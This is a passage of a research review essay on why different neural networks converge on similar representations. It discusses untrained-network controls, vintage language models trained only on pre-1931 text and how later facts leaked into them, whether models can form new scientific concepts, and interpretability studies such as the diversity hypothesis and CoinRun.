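In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) offer an explanation of why neighbours match better across models than distances do. They propose that a model represents an object as a weighted sum of directions, one for each of its attributes, and that the attributes are the same in all models but the weights differ. Suppose that cats and dogs share the attributes "animal", "pet" and "four-legged". If one model gives each attribute a weight of 1, the similarity between cat and dog is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. If another gives "pet" a weight of 2, the similarity is 1 + 2² + 1 = 6. A lorry has none of these attributes, so both models place the cat nearer to the dog than to the lorry, but the distance between cat and dog differs.

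To test this, the researchers used sparse autoencoders to extract attributes from different models. These attributes usually agreed more between vision and language models than the models' original activity did. This supports the proposal, but Korznikov and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders can miss most rare features, so agreement may have improved mainly for common attributes. Bangachev and colleagues also found that language models and text-embedding models agreed more on common words than on rare ones. This pattern is consistent with an error that halves when a word becomes four times as frequent, as expected if each model were estimating the same thing from a limited sample.

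Another test of linear structure compares the direction from one concept to another, such as from cat to dog, across models. In *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) rescaled the activity of 44 vision and language models and rotated each pair of models into the closest possible alignment before comparing these directions. The measure resembles an abstraction score calculated between networks instead of between contexts. The average cosine similarity was 0.91 between language models, 0.73 between vision models and 0.49 between language and vision models.

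For individual pictures and captions, the score between vision and language models was only about 0.30. Each concept's position was an average over many examples, which removes much of the detail that varies among them. The higher score for concepts is therefore consistent with Koepke and colleagues' finding that models agree best on broad categories.

### Untrained networks

If training makes models more alike, trained models should agree more than models with random weights. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, tested this with 14 language models from 8 families. They gave the models 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness, recorded the activity at the last position of each problem, and compared all 91 pairs of models. They then made the same comparison with untrained versions:

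| | Trained models | Untrained models |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.612 | 0.864 |
| Shared neighbours | 0.435 | 0.592 |

Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity between language models comes from their architecture, and that training makes them less similar. Transformers with random weights still combine words in similar ways, so problems with similar wording can end up close together in all of them. Width alone cannot explain the result, because the neighbourhood scores show the same pattern and would be below 0.01 by chance.

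Trained models can score lower on total similarity in this comparison and still share more abstractions than untrained ones, because training could replace one kind of similarity with another. For example, two untrained models might agree because they both group problems by wording. After training, they might agree less overall but both group problems by meaning.

Similarity between trained models also depended on the layer. The dividing point was the first layer at which a linear probe could predict better than chance whether the answer would be correct. CKA was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. The earlier layers of trained models were about as similar as untrained models were on average. The low overall score for trained models may come mostly from later layers, where each model computes its own answer.

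Other experiments give the opposite result. *Displacement Geometry* reports scores near zero for untrained networks, and *The Platonic Defense* (2026) reports that trained encoders align 30 to 100 times more than untrained ones. Shang and colleagues rescale the main directions of activity to give them equal weight. This would remove most of the untrained networks' advantage if they agree mainly along a few dominant directions. The kind of input may matter too, since untrained models agree more easily when they receive the same words than when one receives pixels and the other text.

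Architecture affects a network's representations before training. *To Align or Not To Align* (2026) found that two untrained vision networks with the same architecture shared about 83% of their neighbours, compared with 54% for networks from different families. Training then moved every network far from its starting arrangement.

A similar control weakens some of the evidence from brains. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 brain-scanning studies, several of which found that larger language models predict people's brain activity better. When one study in the review compared trained models with untrained ones of the same design and width, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed.

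Usama and Chang also tested whether models use what they share. They used a probe to predict from one model's activity whether its answer was correct. On other models, the probe was 66% accurate, only slightly better than the 62.9% from always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions the probe used changed 1.5% of answers in one test and 5.5% in a larger one. Except in mathematics, models were also more similar on problems most of them got wrong than on those most got right. High similarity is therefore weak evidence that models have found the same correct way to reason.

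### Three explanations of the remaining agreement

The agreement that survives these tests could have three sources. Models may learn the same structure because it exists in the world. They may learn it because people produced the data, so that different data sets contain the same human categories. Or similar architectures may lead models to arrange their inputs in similar ways. The explanations give different expectations for the following comparisons:

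| Comparison | Shared world | Shared human-made data | Shared architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained networks with similar designs | No agreement | No agreement | Agreement |
| Vision and language models trained on web data | Agreement | Agreement | Little agreement |
| Networks with different designs, trained on separate recordings that people did not select | Agreement | No agreement | No agreement |

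The untrained language models are good evidence that architecture contributes to agreement between models. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model's architectural family predicted its agreement with other models better than its training organisation or data source did, although these factors often vary together in ready-made models. Architecture is a much weaker explanation for agreement between vision and language models, because an architecture alone contains no information about which picture belongs with which caption.

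*Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) provides experimental evidence that shared training data contributes to similarity between models. It varied how many training examples and tasks two models had in common, and overlap affected similarity most when both increased together. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer* studied four language models. Words on related topics clustered reliably in three of them, but true synonyms clustered reliably in only one. Words on the same topic often appear in the same texts, so this suggests that the models share the statistics of their training text more than its meaning.

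Yet shared statistics can also reflect the world. Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how often they appeared near each other in photographs, and separately by how language models represented colour words. Both arrangements roughly matched the way people perceive colours. No caption linked the photographs to the words, so a direct overlap in data can't explain the match. But human vision may have influenced both the photographs and the words, since people took the photographs and named the colours.

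Constructed worlds avoid this problem. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) trained networks on different geometric tasks, such as judging distances, angles and compass directions, within the same artificial world. The networks developed similar representations although they had no task in common, which supports the claim that a shared world can produce agreement. Architecture may also have contributed, because the experiment compared matching layers of similar networks. The experiment also can't show how much of the agreement between large models comes from a shared world.

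Astronomy allows a test with real data, because physical measurements provide a standard that does not depend on human descriptions. *The Platonic Universe* (2025) proposed using astronomy to check whether models converge on the underlying physics. *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics* (2026) then compared 36 models on four data sets in which different surveys had observed the same objects. If two models represent a galaxy's physical properties in the same way, a predictor fitted to one model's activity should also work on the other's. A similar arrangement of the models' final representations was not enough for predictors to transfer between them. Similarity between models also did not identify the layers that best predicted physical quantities. Some of the failure may come from missing information, because instruments differ in resolution and in the wavelengths they record.

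Researchers would have to vary all three causes independently to separate the explanations in one experiment. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025) did part of this. It trained the same architecture from scratch on 10 million everyday images, 10 million images of cells or 10 million satellite images, and compared the networks with human brains. But the image sets differ in both their subject matter and how people collected them, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Models trained on old and modern text have a related limitation, because people wrote both.

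Researchers could use a simulation to vary the world and the sample separately. They could build two worlds with different rules for how objects move, and sample each in two ways, such as with mostly heavy objects or mostly light ones. They could then train networks with different architectures on pictures from one sample and force-sensor readings from another. Comparing the networks would require many items, shuffled and untrained baselines, and a test of whether probes transfer between networks.

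If networks with different architectures agreed closely whenever their worlds had the same rules, even with different samples, and much less when only the samples matched, the shared world would be the best explanation. The opposite result would favour shared data. If only networks with the same architecture agreed, architecture would be the main cause. Even a clear result for the shared world would need confirmation on real recordings that people had not selected, because a simulated world contains only the structure its designers put there.

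## Whether a network can form concepts that its training data lacks

If models agree because people produced their training data, they may also be limited to the concepts those people had. Suppose a network has seen pictures of red squares, red circles and blue circles. If it has consistent directions for shape and colour, it can combine them to represent a blue square, which it has never seen. A concept such as "fits through this slot" is harder to form, because the network has never had to compute it, although size and shape together determine it. The network cannot learn "magnetic" from the pictures, because nothing in them determines whether an object is magnetic. Kwon and colleagues proved something similar for simple attention models, which can solve new combinations of their training tasks but not tasks outside the span of those tasks.

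Scientific discoveries are a poor test of whether ordinary language models can form new concepts, because the models have already read about them. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested a model with 20 billion parameters on five pairs of rival explanations, such as Einstein's and Lorentz's accounts of moving bodies. The model had to pick the explanation that reinterpreted the evidence. It was right 87% of the time when the episodes were named, but only 48% of the time when neutral labels replaced the names. Guessing would give 50%. Einstein against Lorentz was an exception, with 12 correct answers out of 12 even with neutral labels. The averages are rough because there were so few pairs, but they suggest that much of the model's apparent judgement was recall.

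A vintage language model, trained only on text written before a chosen year, should not have this problem, because it can't recall later discoveries if its training data really stop at that year.

### Talkie and its modern twin

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present a vintage language model with 13 billion parameters, released in April 2026. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. They also trained a "modern twin" on web pages, with the same architecture and amount of computation, so comparing the two models largely isolates the effect of the data.

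The twins performed similarly on core tests of language understanding and numeracy, but talkie did worse on tests of knowledge. Removing questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930, and so concerned things talkie had never read about, roughly halved the gap.

A programming test addresses the question of new concepts more directly. Levine and colleagues gave vintage and modern models of several sizes a set of problems in Python, a language that appeared in 1991. Each prompt included a few example programs, and a problem counted as solved if any of 100 attempts worked. The vintage models solved far fewer problems than the modern ones, though they improved slowly with scale. Every correct program from the vintage models was either a single simple line or a small edit of an example.

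In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a program that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, so that "a" becomes "f". Talkie had to write a program to decode the message. It copied the encoding program and changed one plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. But ciphers and inverse operations are much older than 1931, and the prompt supplied the Python. The result is at most weak evidence that talkie could apply an old abstraction in an unfamiliar notation, because in 100 attempts it could have found the one-character change by luck.

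Levine and colleagues also measured how surprising talkie found nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. The measure is

surprise = −log₂(probability of the text) / length in bytes

Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This shows that the cutoff had an effect, but an unfamiliar name or turn of phrase can make a description surprising even when the idea is familiar.

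### Leaked facts and other confounds

Some text written after Talkie's 1930 cutoff leaked into its training data. When asked who was US president in 1936, the model named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed New Deal laws. Levine and colleagues report that it also has some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Later text can get in when a document carries the wrong date, or when an old document has a modern introduction or footnote.

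Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tried to measure such leaks. Their own model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and a corpus of 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913. They asked several vintage models about 1,744 historical events and counted how often each could add correct information to the description in the question:

| Model | Cutoff | Events before cutoff | Events after cutoff |
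|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, chat version | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, larger instruction set | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |

The last column can understate leakage, because a model that recalls little of what it read will also recall little of what leaked. If talkie recalled leaked events as readily as earlier ones, about 0.9 / 53.3, or 1.7%, of later events would have leaked. The true share is probably higher, because leaked events are likely to appear in fewer documents than earlier ones and so be harder to recall. The same calculation gives about 3% for TypewriterLM. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to periodicals that the library catalogue had dated by their first issue.

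Dating is harder still when the books carry no dates. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) describes a model of classical Chinese whose training data was supposed to stop at 1840. The first attempt dated each book by the first dynasty named in its opening lines. This placed a writer who died in 1929 in the sixth century, because his surname, Liang, is also the name of a dynasty. Most of the resulting corpus stopped at 1644, but twentieth-century material was scattered through it. The model trained on it explained "fire-wheel carriage", a nineteenth-century term, as what people now call a train. After Liu redated and cleaned the books, a new model answered that the carriage got its name because it has the force of fire. That answer is a sensible guess from the parts of the phrase and shows no sign of the concept of a train.

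Talkie and its twin also differ in the quality of their training text. Everything printed before 1931 has to be scanned, and scanning software makes many errors. In controlled experiments by Levine and colleagues, models trained on ordinary scans learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer software makes fewer errors but sometimes inserts modern facts. The mix of subjects differs too, because Talkie's text includes patents and case law while its twin's comes from web pages. Levine and colleagues suspect that scanning errors and subject matter explain the gap that remained between the models after they removed anachronistic questions.

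A model's low score on a modern test may also partly reflect unfamiliar language. Luo and colleagues had a modern model rewrite everyday questions about topics such as cooking and fishing in older prose. TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36% to 40%, Talkie's hardly changed, and that of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66% to 54%. Removing modern topics without changing the style had made little difference to any of the models.

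Training a vintage model to chat exposes it to more modern influence. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's answers during training and added conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. After this process, an earlier, smaller talkie wrote in the numbered lists typical of web articles. Luo and colleagues limited modern influence by taking TypewriterLM's training answers from old documents, using only words in the source passage and a short list of function words. The versions without chat training are therefore safer evidence about which concepts a model can form, though they are harder to question.

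### What the twins have in common

*Chronologic* tests how well models represent the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Chronologic*, took 866 questions from 187 texts of the period. Each question specifies a context, such as a history of Indian education published in 1922 by a nationalist physician. The researchers compared the probability that a model gave to the authentic answer with the probabilities it gave to wrong or anachronistic ones. The twins chose the authentic answer this often:

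| Type of question | Talkie | Modern twin |
|---|---|---|
| Filling gaps in a text | 39.5% | 18.2% |
| Writing in a given context | 24.9% | 13.6% |
| Knowledge and inference | 44.0% | 34.1% |

The same architecture gives quite different probabilities after training on different text. Some of the difference comes from style, because modern phrasing can affect the probability of a long answer more than its content does. The smaller gap on knowledge and inference may better indicate how much the twins' concepts differ.

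When the models had to write their own answers, large modern models did much better than talkie. GPT-6 Astra scored 93 out of 100 on filling gaps and 71 on writing in context, compared with 6 and 33 for talkie's chat version. It also matched the style of a requested year more closely, with an average error of 4 years, compared with nearly 13 for talkie. Underwood and colleagues point out that training only on old text does not teach a model to tell one decade from another. The modern models are also far more capable in general, so the result does not show that modern text is a better source of old concepts.

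All these tests concern the twins' outputs. No published study appears to have compared their internal features, although both models are available to download. Researchers could give both models the same passages and apply the measures and controls already used on other models. The most informative passages would describe things unknown in 1930, such as stored computer programs. If talkie's features grouped these descriptions in the same way as its twin's, talkie would have a basis for the concept without having read about it. A difference would be harder to interpret because of the scanning errors.

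### Attempts to rediscover quantum theory and relativity

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Talkie's training data ends too late to test this, but Levine and colleagues suggest trying it on later ideas, including those in the helicopter patent of 1935 and Turing's 1936 paper on computation.

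Michael Hla, an independent researcher, tested a 3.29-billion-parameter model called GPT-1900 on physics. The fullest available account of the results is *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article that summarises a report in *Nature*. Hla gave the model observations that were available at the time, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and the thought experiment about a lift that helped lead Einstein to general relativity. The model mostly failed, and often seemed to imitate the phrasing of old physics texts. Its best answer was that light breaks up into many separate pulses.

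That answer is close to the idea of light quanta, but Newton had already proposed that light consists of particles, and nineteenth-century books discuss this. The new part of Einstein's 1905 explanation was a link between energy and frequency:

energy of one quantum = h × frequency

where h is a constant. It explains why brighter light releases more electrons but not faster ones, while light of higher frequency releases faster ones. An answer with this link, or a prediction that followed from it, would be much better evidence of a new concept than the word "pulses".

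The cutoff is also less strict than the model's name suggests. According to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, a description that Hla published with one version, the standard base model was trained on some data from after 1900, and Hla trained a separate series to exclude it. *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)* says that the model underlying the physics models was trained further on physics texts from before 1905. Max Planck introduced energy quanta in 1900 and Lorentz published his equations for moving bodies in 1904, so such texts could contain important parts of the answer. Luo and colleagues add that Hla's fine-tuning used answers that modern language models wrote freely.

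These leaks would make any success less impressive, but they can't explain why the model failed. A simpler explanation is that the model is weak. The base version of GPT-1900 scored 37% on an easy set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren, where guessing gives about 25%. A person with that score would not discover relativity, so the experiment provides little evidence about what a much larger vintage model could do.

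Depending on the cutoff year, the training data can also already contain the hardest part of a discovery. Einstein had the central idea of general relativity in 1907, so physics texts up to 1911 could include it. A model trained on those texts would still have to turn the published principle into equations, which is difficult, but it would not have to invent the principle.

### Zahavy's argument that language models cannot invent axioms

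Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that scale would not help. Zahavy distinguishes three kinds of reasoning: deduction works out what follows from given premises, induction finds a general rule in many observations, and abduction proposes an explanation for something surprising, often from a single case. Zahavy claims that language models are good at induction and increasingly good at deduction, but that their structure prevents the kind of abduction that produces new axioms.

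The main example is general relativity. In Newton's physics, a falling body obeys

inertial mass × acceleration = gravitational mass × g

Inertial mass is a body's resistance to being accelerated, and gravitational mass is how strongly gravity pulls on it. Newtonian mechanics doesn't require them to be equal, but by Einstein's time experiments had shown that they were, to about one part in a billion. The two masses therefore cancel in the equation for a falling body, and everything falls with the same acceleration g.

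Einstein imagined a physicist in a closed box that accelerates steadily through empty space. When the physicist lets go of several objects, the floor reaches them all at the same moment, just as if they had fallen on Earth. Einstein concluded that the two situations are physically the same, which is the equivalence principle. In neural network terms, this is a new abstraction, a variable with the same value for a box at rest on Earth and a box accelerating in space.

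Zahavy argues that induction could not have produced Einstein's equivalence principle, because there was almost no error to learn from. Newton's laws fitted nearly every measurement. The one known exception was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet. A system that looked for the simplest correction would probably have added a planet too, since replacing ordinary geometry with curved space complicates a theory before simplifying it. Deduction could not have produced the principle either, because it needs premises to start from. Zahavy concludes that Einstein relied on an imagined physical experience, which a model trained on text cannot have.

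The historical part of this argument is strong. It also agrees with the behaviour of the orbital model that predicted planets accurately without Newton's law. Special relativity offers an even clearer case. Lorentz's equations include

t′ = (t − vx / c²) / √(1 − v² / c²)

where v is the speed of a moving observer, x is a position and c is the speed of light. For a clock moving at 60% of the speed of light, t′ is 8 seconds when t is 10. Henri Poincaré treated t′ as a fictitious time, while Einstein took it to be the time that the moving clock really shows. The formula is the same in both cases, so fitting it to data could not have favoured one reading over the other.

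The inference from Einstein to language models is less convincing. Every physicist before 1907 had felt the floor press against their feet, so that sensation can't be what set Einstein apart. The thought experiment also fits into a short paragraph, and old books contain many descriptions of falling, lifting and pressing. Whether text conveys enough about these experiences has to be tested, because one historical example can't settle it. Zahavy accepts that puzzles in which a solver infers a hidden rule from two to five examples already require an abductive leap, but holds that they lack the physical simulation.

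Zahavy proposes using world models, networks that simulate an environment in which a program can act, for instance by cutting the cable of a lift. The program could then observe that everything in the lift falls together. It would still have to treat that observation as a principle. Physicists before Einstein knew the fact but had not taken that step.

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) locates the difficulty elsewhere. A language model gives some probability to statements it has never seen, and a discovery has to come from among these. A standard estimate of how much probability belongs to unseen facts is

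unseen probability ≈ facts seen exactly once / all observations

If a collection contains 10,000 observations and 1,500 facts appear exactly once in it, the chance that the next observation is a fact missing from the collection is about 15%. The paper pictures discoveries as lying on a small frontier of conjectures, with far more falsehoods beyond it. Even the frontier contains hallucinations, which are false statements that models produce in the same way as discoveries.

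On this account, a language model can generate a new axiom but has trouble telling it apart from wrong ones. For example, all the words needed to say that gravity and acceleration are equivalent existed in 1907. But the theory is based on counting statements, and a concept that changes what existing words mean, as Einstein's changed the meaning of "time", may not correspond to any single statement.

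### The mathematics of 2026

In mathematics, a system can check a conjecture without waiting for an experiment, and AI made major progress there in 2026. In May, AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, according to the company's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). The result also implies Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was found with the company's AI, Claude.

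None of these proofs directly contradicts Zahavy, who expected AI to become good at deduction and limited the proposal about physical simulation to the physical sciences. People had stated each problem precisely, using concepts they already had, whereas Einstein had no precisely stated target. People also took part in some of the work. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge as having guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

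But finding a long proof takes more than following rules from premises to conclusion. Mathematicians often work backwards: they look for an intermediate statement that would imply the theorem, then try to prove that statement. Guessing the statement is abduction in Zahavy's sense, because the guess would account for the desired result. Zahavy also writes that every field, including mathematics, requires the abductive jump. If so, systems that settle problems mathematicians had failed to solve for decades must be able to make at least some of these jumps.

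The best evidence about new concepts comes from an AI's work on the Erdős problem. According to 张, Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, calls the AI's disproof a genuine conceptual advance. The AI introduced some new, small-scale abstractions rather than relying on brute force. But it also combined ideas that were already in the mathematical literature, and Mullainathan does not consider the result a leap like Einstein's. The disproof is therefore more than a combination of known steps but less than a new framework.

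Checking that the proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and local smoothing are correct does not show whether they contain new concepts. Both proofs exist in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the first in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Lean checks whether each statement follows, but not whether a definition is original or useful. Every definition in Lean is also built from earlier ones, so formally all of its concepts are combinations. The same is true of human mathematics. A group, for example, is a set with an operation that obeys a few conditions, yet it would be odd to deny that the group was a new concept.

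A more useful criterion is how much a definition shortens proofs. Suppose a proof defines a property in 50 lines and then uses it 200 times, at one line each. That takes 250 lines, while writing out the property every time would take 10,000. A definition that saves this much, and also shortens proofs of other theorems, is an abstraction in the full sense. Researchers could measure the savings from every definition in an AI-written proof and then search the literature for earlier versions of those definitions. Proof length alone is a poor substitute. The first Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis had 17 million lines and a later version had 76,000, but the reduction could come from better concepts or simply from removing repetition.

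A system can also generate its own training data by trying many proofs and learning which ones a checker accepts. Chess networks have similarly formed unfamiliar concepts by playing against themselves. A vintage model trained only on old books lacks this source of data. Physics experiments and observations also provide feedback, but much more slowly. Einstein completed general relativity in 1915, and astronomers first measured the bending of starlight that it predicts in 1919.

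## Whether broader training makes a network's concepts easier to interpret

A feature is interpretable if a person can state and check its meaning. If broad experience leads networks to the concepts that people use, broadly trained networks should have more interpretable features, because people can check only the concepts they recognise. The diversity hypothesis predicts this for networks trained on varied data, and the interpretability researcher Chris Olah has made a similar conjecture about more capable networks.

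### The diversity hypothesis

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed the diversity hypothesis after studying a network that plays a video game. The hypothesis is that a network will usually form interpretable features at a particular level of abstraction if, and only if, its training data vary enough at that level. Edges and colours are low-level, objects are mid-level, and situations such as "an enemy is in the way" are high-level.

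The "only if" direction means that interpretable features need varied data. The reasoning is that people can understand a feature only if it is fairly general, like one that responds to squares of any colour. With little variety, a network can succeed by memorising, so it doesn't need to form general features.

The "if" direction means that diverse data are enough to produce interpretable features. Hilton and colleagues do not expect this to hold strictly, because features must also be relevant to the task. They expect it to hold very often in practice, because a lack of diversity is usually what limits generalisation.

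### The CoinRun experiment

In CoinRun, a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin while avoiding saws, enemies and lava. A program generates the levels at random. According to *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the program first picks a difficulty from 1 to 3, which influences the number of sections, their length and height, and how often obstacles appear.

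Hilton and colleagues trained a convolutional network on the game for about 2 billion time steps. The network chooses moves and also estimates its chance of completing the level. To find out which parts of a hidden layer affect this estimate, the researchers calculated for each unit

attribution = activity × average gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the estimate changes with the unit's activity, averaged as the whole layer's activity rises from zero to its actual value. The attributions sum to the layer's total effect on the estimate. If the estimate is 0.9 and would be 0.5 with the layer at zero, they sum to 0.4, of which a coin might contribute 0.5 and an enemy −0.1. The researchers then grouped the attributions into a few directions, including ones for coins, saws and enemies moving left.

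Editing the weights to remove the saw feature's direction raised the share of levels that the network failed because of saws from 0.37% to 12.76%, while other failures hardly changed. The network therefore used the feature. But making the saws invisible raised the share to 32.20%, so the network also had other ways of detecting them.

To test the effect of diversity, Hilton and colleagues trained networks on fixed sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, with two networks for each number. Two researchers independently judged eight features of each network. They considered whether a feature kept to the same kind of object and whether its effect on the estimate made sense. These are the averages over both networks and both researchers:

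| Training levels | Success on unseen levels | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

Every network completed more than 99% of its training levels, so training performance did not reveal how the networks differed. A network trained on 100 levels seemed to have memorised how long each level lasted, and its features detected irrelevant background objects.

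The dip between 100 and 1,000 levels comes from a single rating. One researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable in one of the networks trained on 100 levels, while the other judged 8.75% interpretable in the same network. The other three pairings of researcher and network average 9% at 100 levels, 10% at 300 and 15% at 1,000. The dip is probably noise, but such a large disagreement shows how subjective the ratings were.

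Interpretability and generalisation improved at different rates. When the number of training levels increased from 100 to 1,000, success on unseen levels rose by 11 percentage points without any gain in interpretable features. From 3,000 to 30,000 levels, success rose by 9 points and the share of interpretable features rose by 50 points. This sharp rise in interpretability resembles the thresholds for learning general rules, but the early gains in success must have come from something the ratings did not capture.

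The researchers did not see how many levels each network had trained on, but they could partly guess it, because networks that had memorised their levels produced smoother graphs of the estimated chance of success. They also stopped rating once the trend looked clear, which may have exaggerated the trend. Hilton and colleagues call the results primarily illustrative and the hypothesis "highly unproven".

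### Why only the object features became clear

The interpretable features were concentrated in the third of the network's five convolutional layers, which located objects. Hilton and colleagues point out that CoinRun randomises its levels by rearranging those objects. The game has few visual patterns, and the low-level features seemed to be mostly memorised arrangements of colours. Its rules are also few and simple, and the high-level features seemed to be mixtures of object combinations that were hard to decipher.

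This pattern fits the hypothesis, but a single game with one kind of variety cannot establish it. The architecture also made the network easier to interpret. The researchers had modified a standard design for this purpose, and the change that seemed to matter most was reducing the number of convolutional layers from 12 to 5, which gathered the object features into one layer instead of spreading them over several.

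To add low-level variety, Hilton and colleagues retrained the network with randomly generated pictures for CoinRun's objects, and separately with noise added to the images. They then used gradients to create the image that would most strongly activate a given feature. This method often produces recognisable patterns for networks trained on photographs. With CoinRun it produced clouds of colour, and the extra variety made no noticeable difference.

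They suggest that the network could still win by detecting small groups of pixels, so variety may matter only when the task requires a network to handle it. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute. Unless researchers specify in advance which variety is relevant, a defender can respond to any case where varied data fail to produce clear features by saying that the variety was irrelevant to the task.

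### Olah's curve

Olah, who was also one of the researchers on the CoinRun study, had earlier sketched how interpretability might change as networks become more powerful. Hubinger (2019), in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, describes the curve, while cautioning that the account is an interpretation of Olah's beliefs. It has four stages:

| Strength of the model | Its concepts | Suggested reason |
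|---|---|---|
| Very simple | Clear | A person can read its few coefficients directly |
| Middling | Confused | It lacks the capacity to express the concepts it needs |
| Up to about human level | Crisp | It can express concepts like those people use |
| Beyond human level | Crisp but alien | It finds better concepts than people have |

A weak network might recognise dogs from a mixture of fur texture, grass and collars because it cannot represent a dog's shape in every pose. This mixture is harder to describe than the concept "dog". Olah's main evidence was that InceptionV1, an image network, seemed to have clearer features than AlexNet, an older and less accurate one.

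Researchers could study the last stage in superhuman chess networks. Hubinger suspects that the fall in interpretability at that stage depends on who is interpreting the network. A person with AI assistance might still understand a network that an unaided person no longer could.

### The dispute over the confused stage

The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda doubts that language models go through a confused stage. In an exchange quoted in *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, Nanda says that one-layer transformers are easier to interpret than large ones, whereas tiny image networks are very hard to interpret. The post's author replied that one-layer transformers might be in the simple, clear stage and current large models still in the confused one. Without an independent way to tell which stage a model is in, this explanation could fit almost any result.

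Olah cautioned in the discussion that the graph, which came from a talk in about 2017, expressed only a vague intuition. Olah still thought that some networks become harder to understand and then easier. For recognising handwritten digits, a network with no hidden layer is easy to understand and one with a single hidden layer is very hard. Large convolutional networks are perhaps slightly easier, AlexNet is noticeably clearer, and InceptionV1 is clearer still. But these were informal impressions, and the networks differ in their training data as well as their power.

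Olah listed several explanations besides limited capacity. Small networks may have overfitted easier data sets, which would make the diversity hypothesis a rival explanation of the same curve. More powerful image networks may have less superposition, with each unit responding to fewer unrelated things. Overfitting may also increase superposition, because features for very specific cases are rarely active and can easily share units. Alternatively, the pattern may be specific to vision. Another commenter suggested that networks that take separate symbols as input form cleaner procedures, while image networks must use many weights to turn pixels into anything meaningful.

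InceptionV1 is more accurate than AlexNet but much smaller, with about 7 million weights compared with about 60 million. If Olah's impression was right and InceptionV1 is also easier to interpret, the comparison supports a link between interpretability and skill or design, rather than size.

Olah considers superposition the main influence on how interpretable language models are. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found strong superposition in these models. In the paper's simplified model, networks of the same width had a lower loss when they used more superposition. As a model improves, its individual units could therefore become harder to interpret, even if its concepts were becoming clearer.

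Part of the dispute may also come from measuring different quantities. Suppose people understand 9 of a small network's 10 functions and 300 of a large network's 1,000. They understand a smaller share of the large network, 30% rather than 90%, but more than thirty times as many functions. A commenter similarly suggested that a version of Olah's curve might hold for the total capability people can interpret rather than the proportion.

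### Tests with vision models

The first large test found that scale did not make networks easier to interpret. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) compared nine networks, examining about 84 units in each. People saw nine pictures that strongly activated a unit and nine that barely activated it, then judged which of two new pictures activated it more. Of the over 130,000 answers collected, about 76,000 passed quality checks.

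People were right about 80% of the time for all nine networks, compared with 50% for guessing. No network did better than GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), although it was the smallest and nearly a decade old. The newest designs did slightly worse. The task was easy because the new pictures came from the extremes of each unit's activity. When the researchers used slightly less extreme pictures for two of the networks, accuracy dropped sharply.

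Two comparisons kept the architecture the same but changed the training data from about 1 million labelled pictures to 400 million captioned pictures from the web. Average interpretability did not improve. In the web-trained networks, however, later layers were much more interpretable than earlier ones, and Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that large-scale training may help later layers at the expense of early ones. This would fit the diversity hypothesis if web pictures mainly add variety in objects and scenes. But the web-trained networks also had a different task, matching pictures to captions, and the words could have made their later layers more interpretable.

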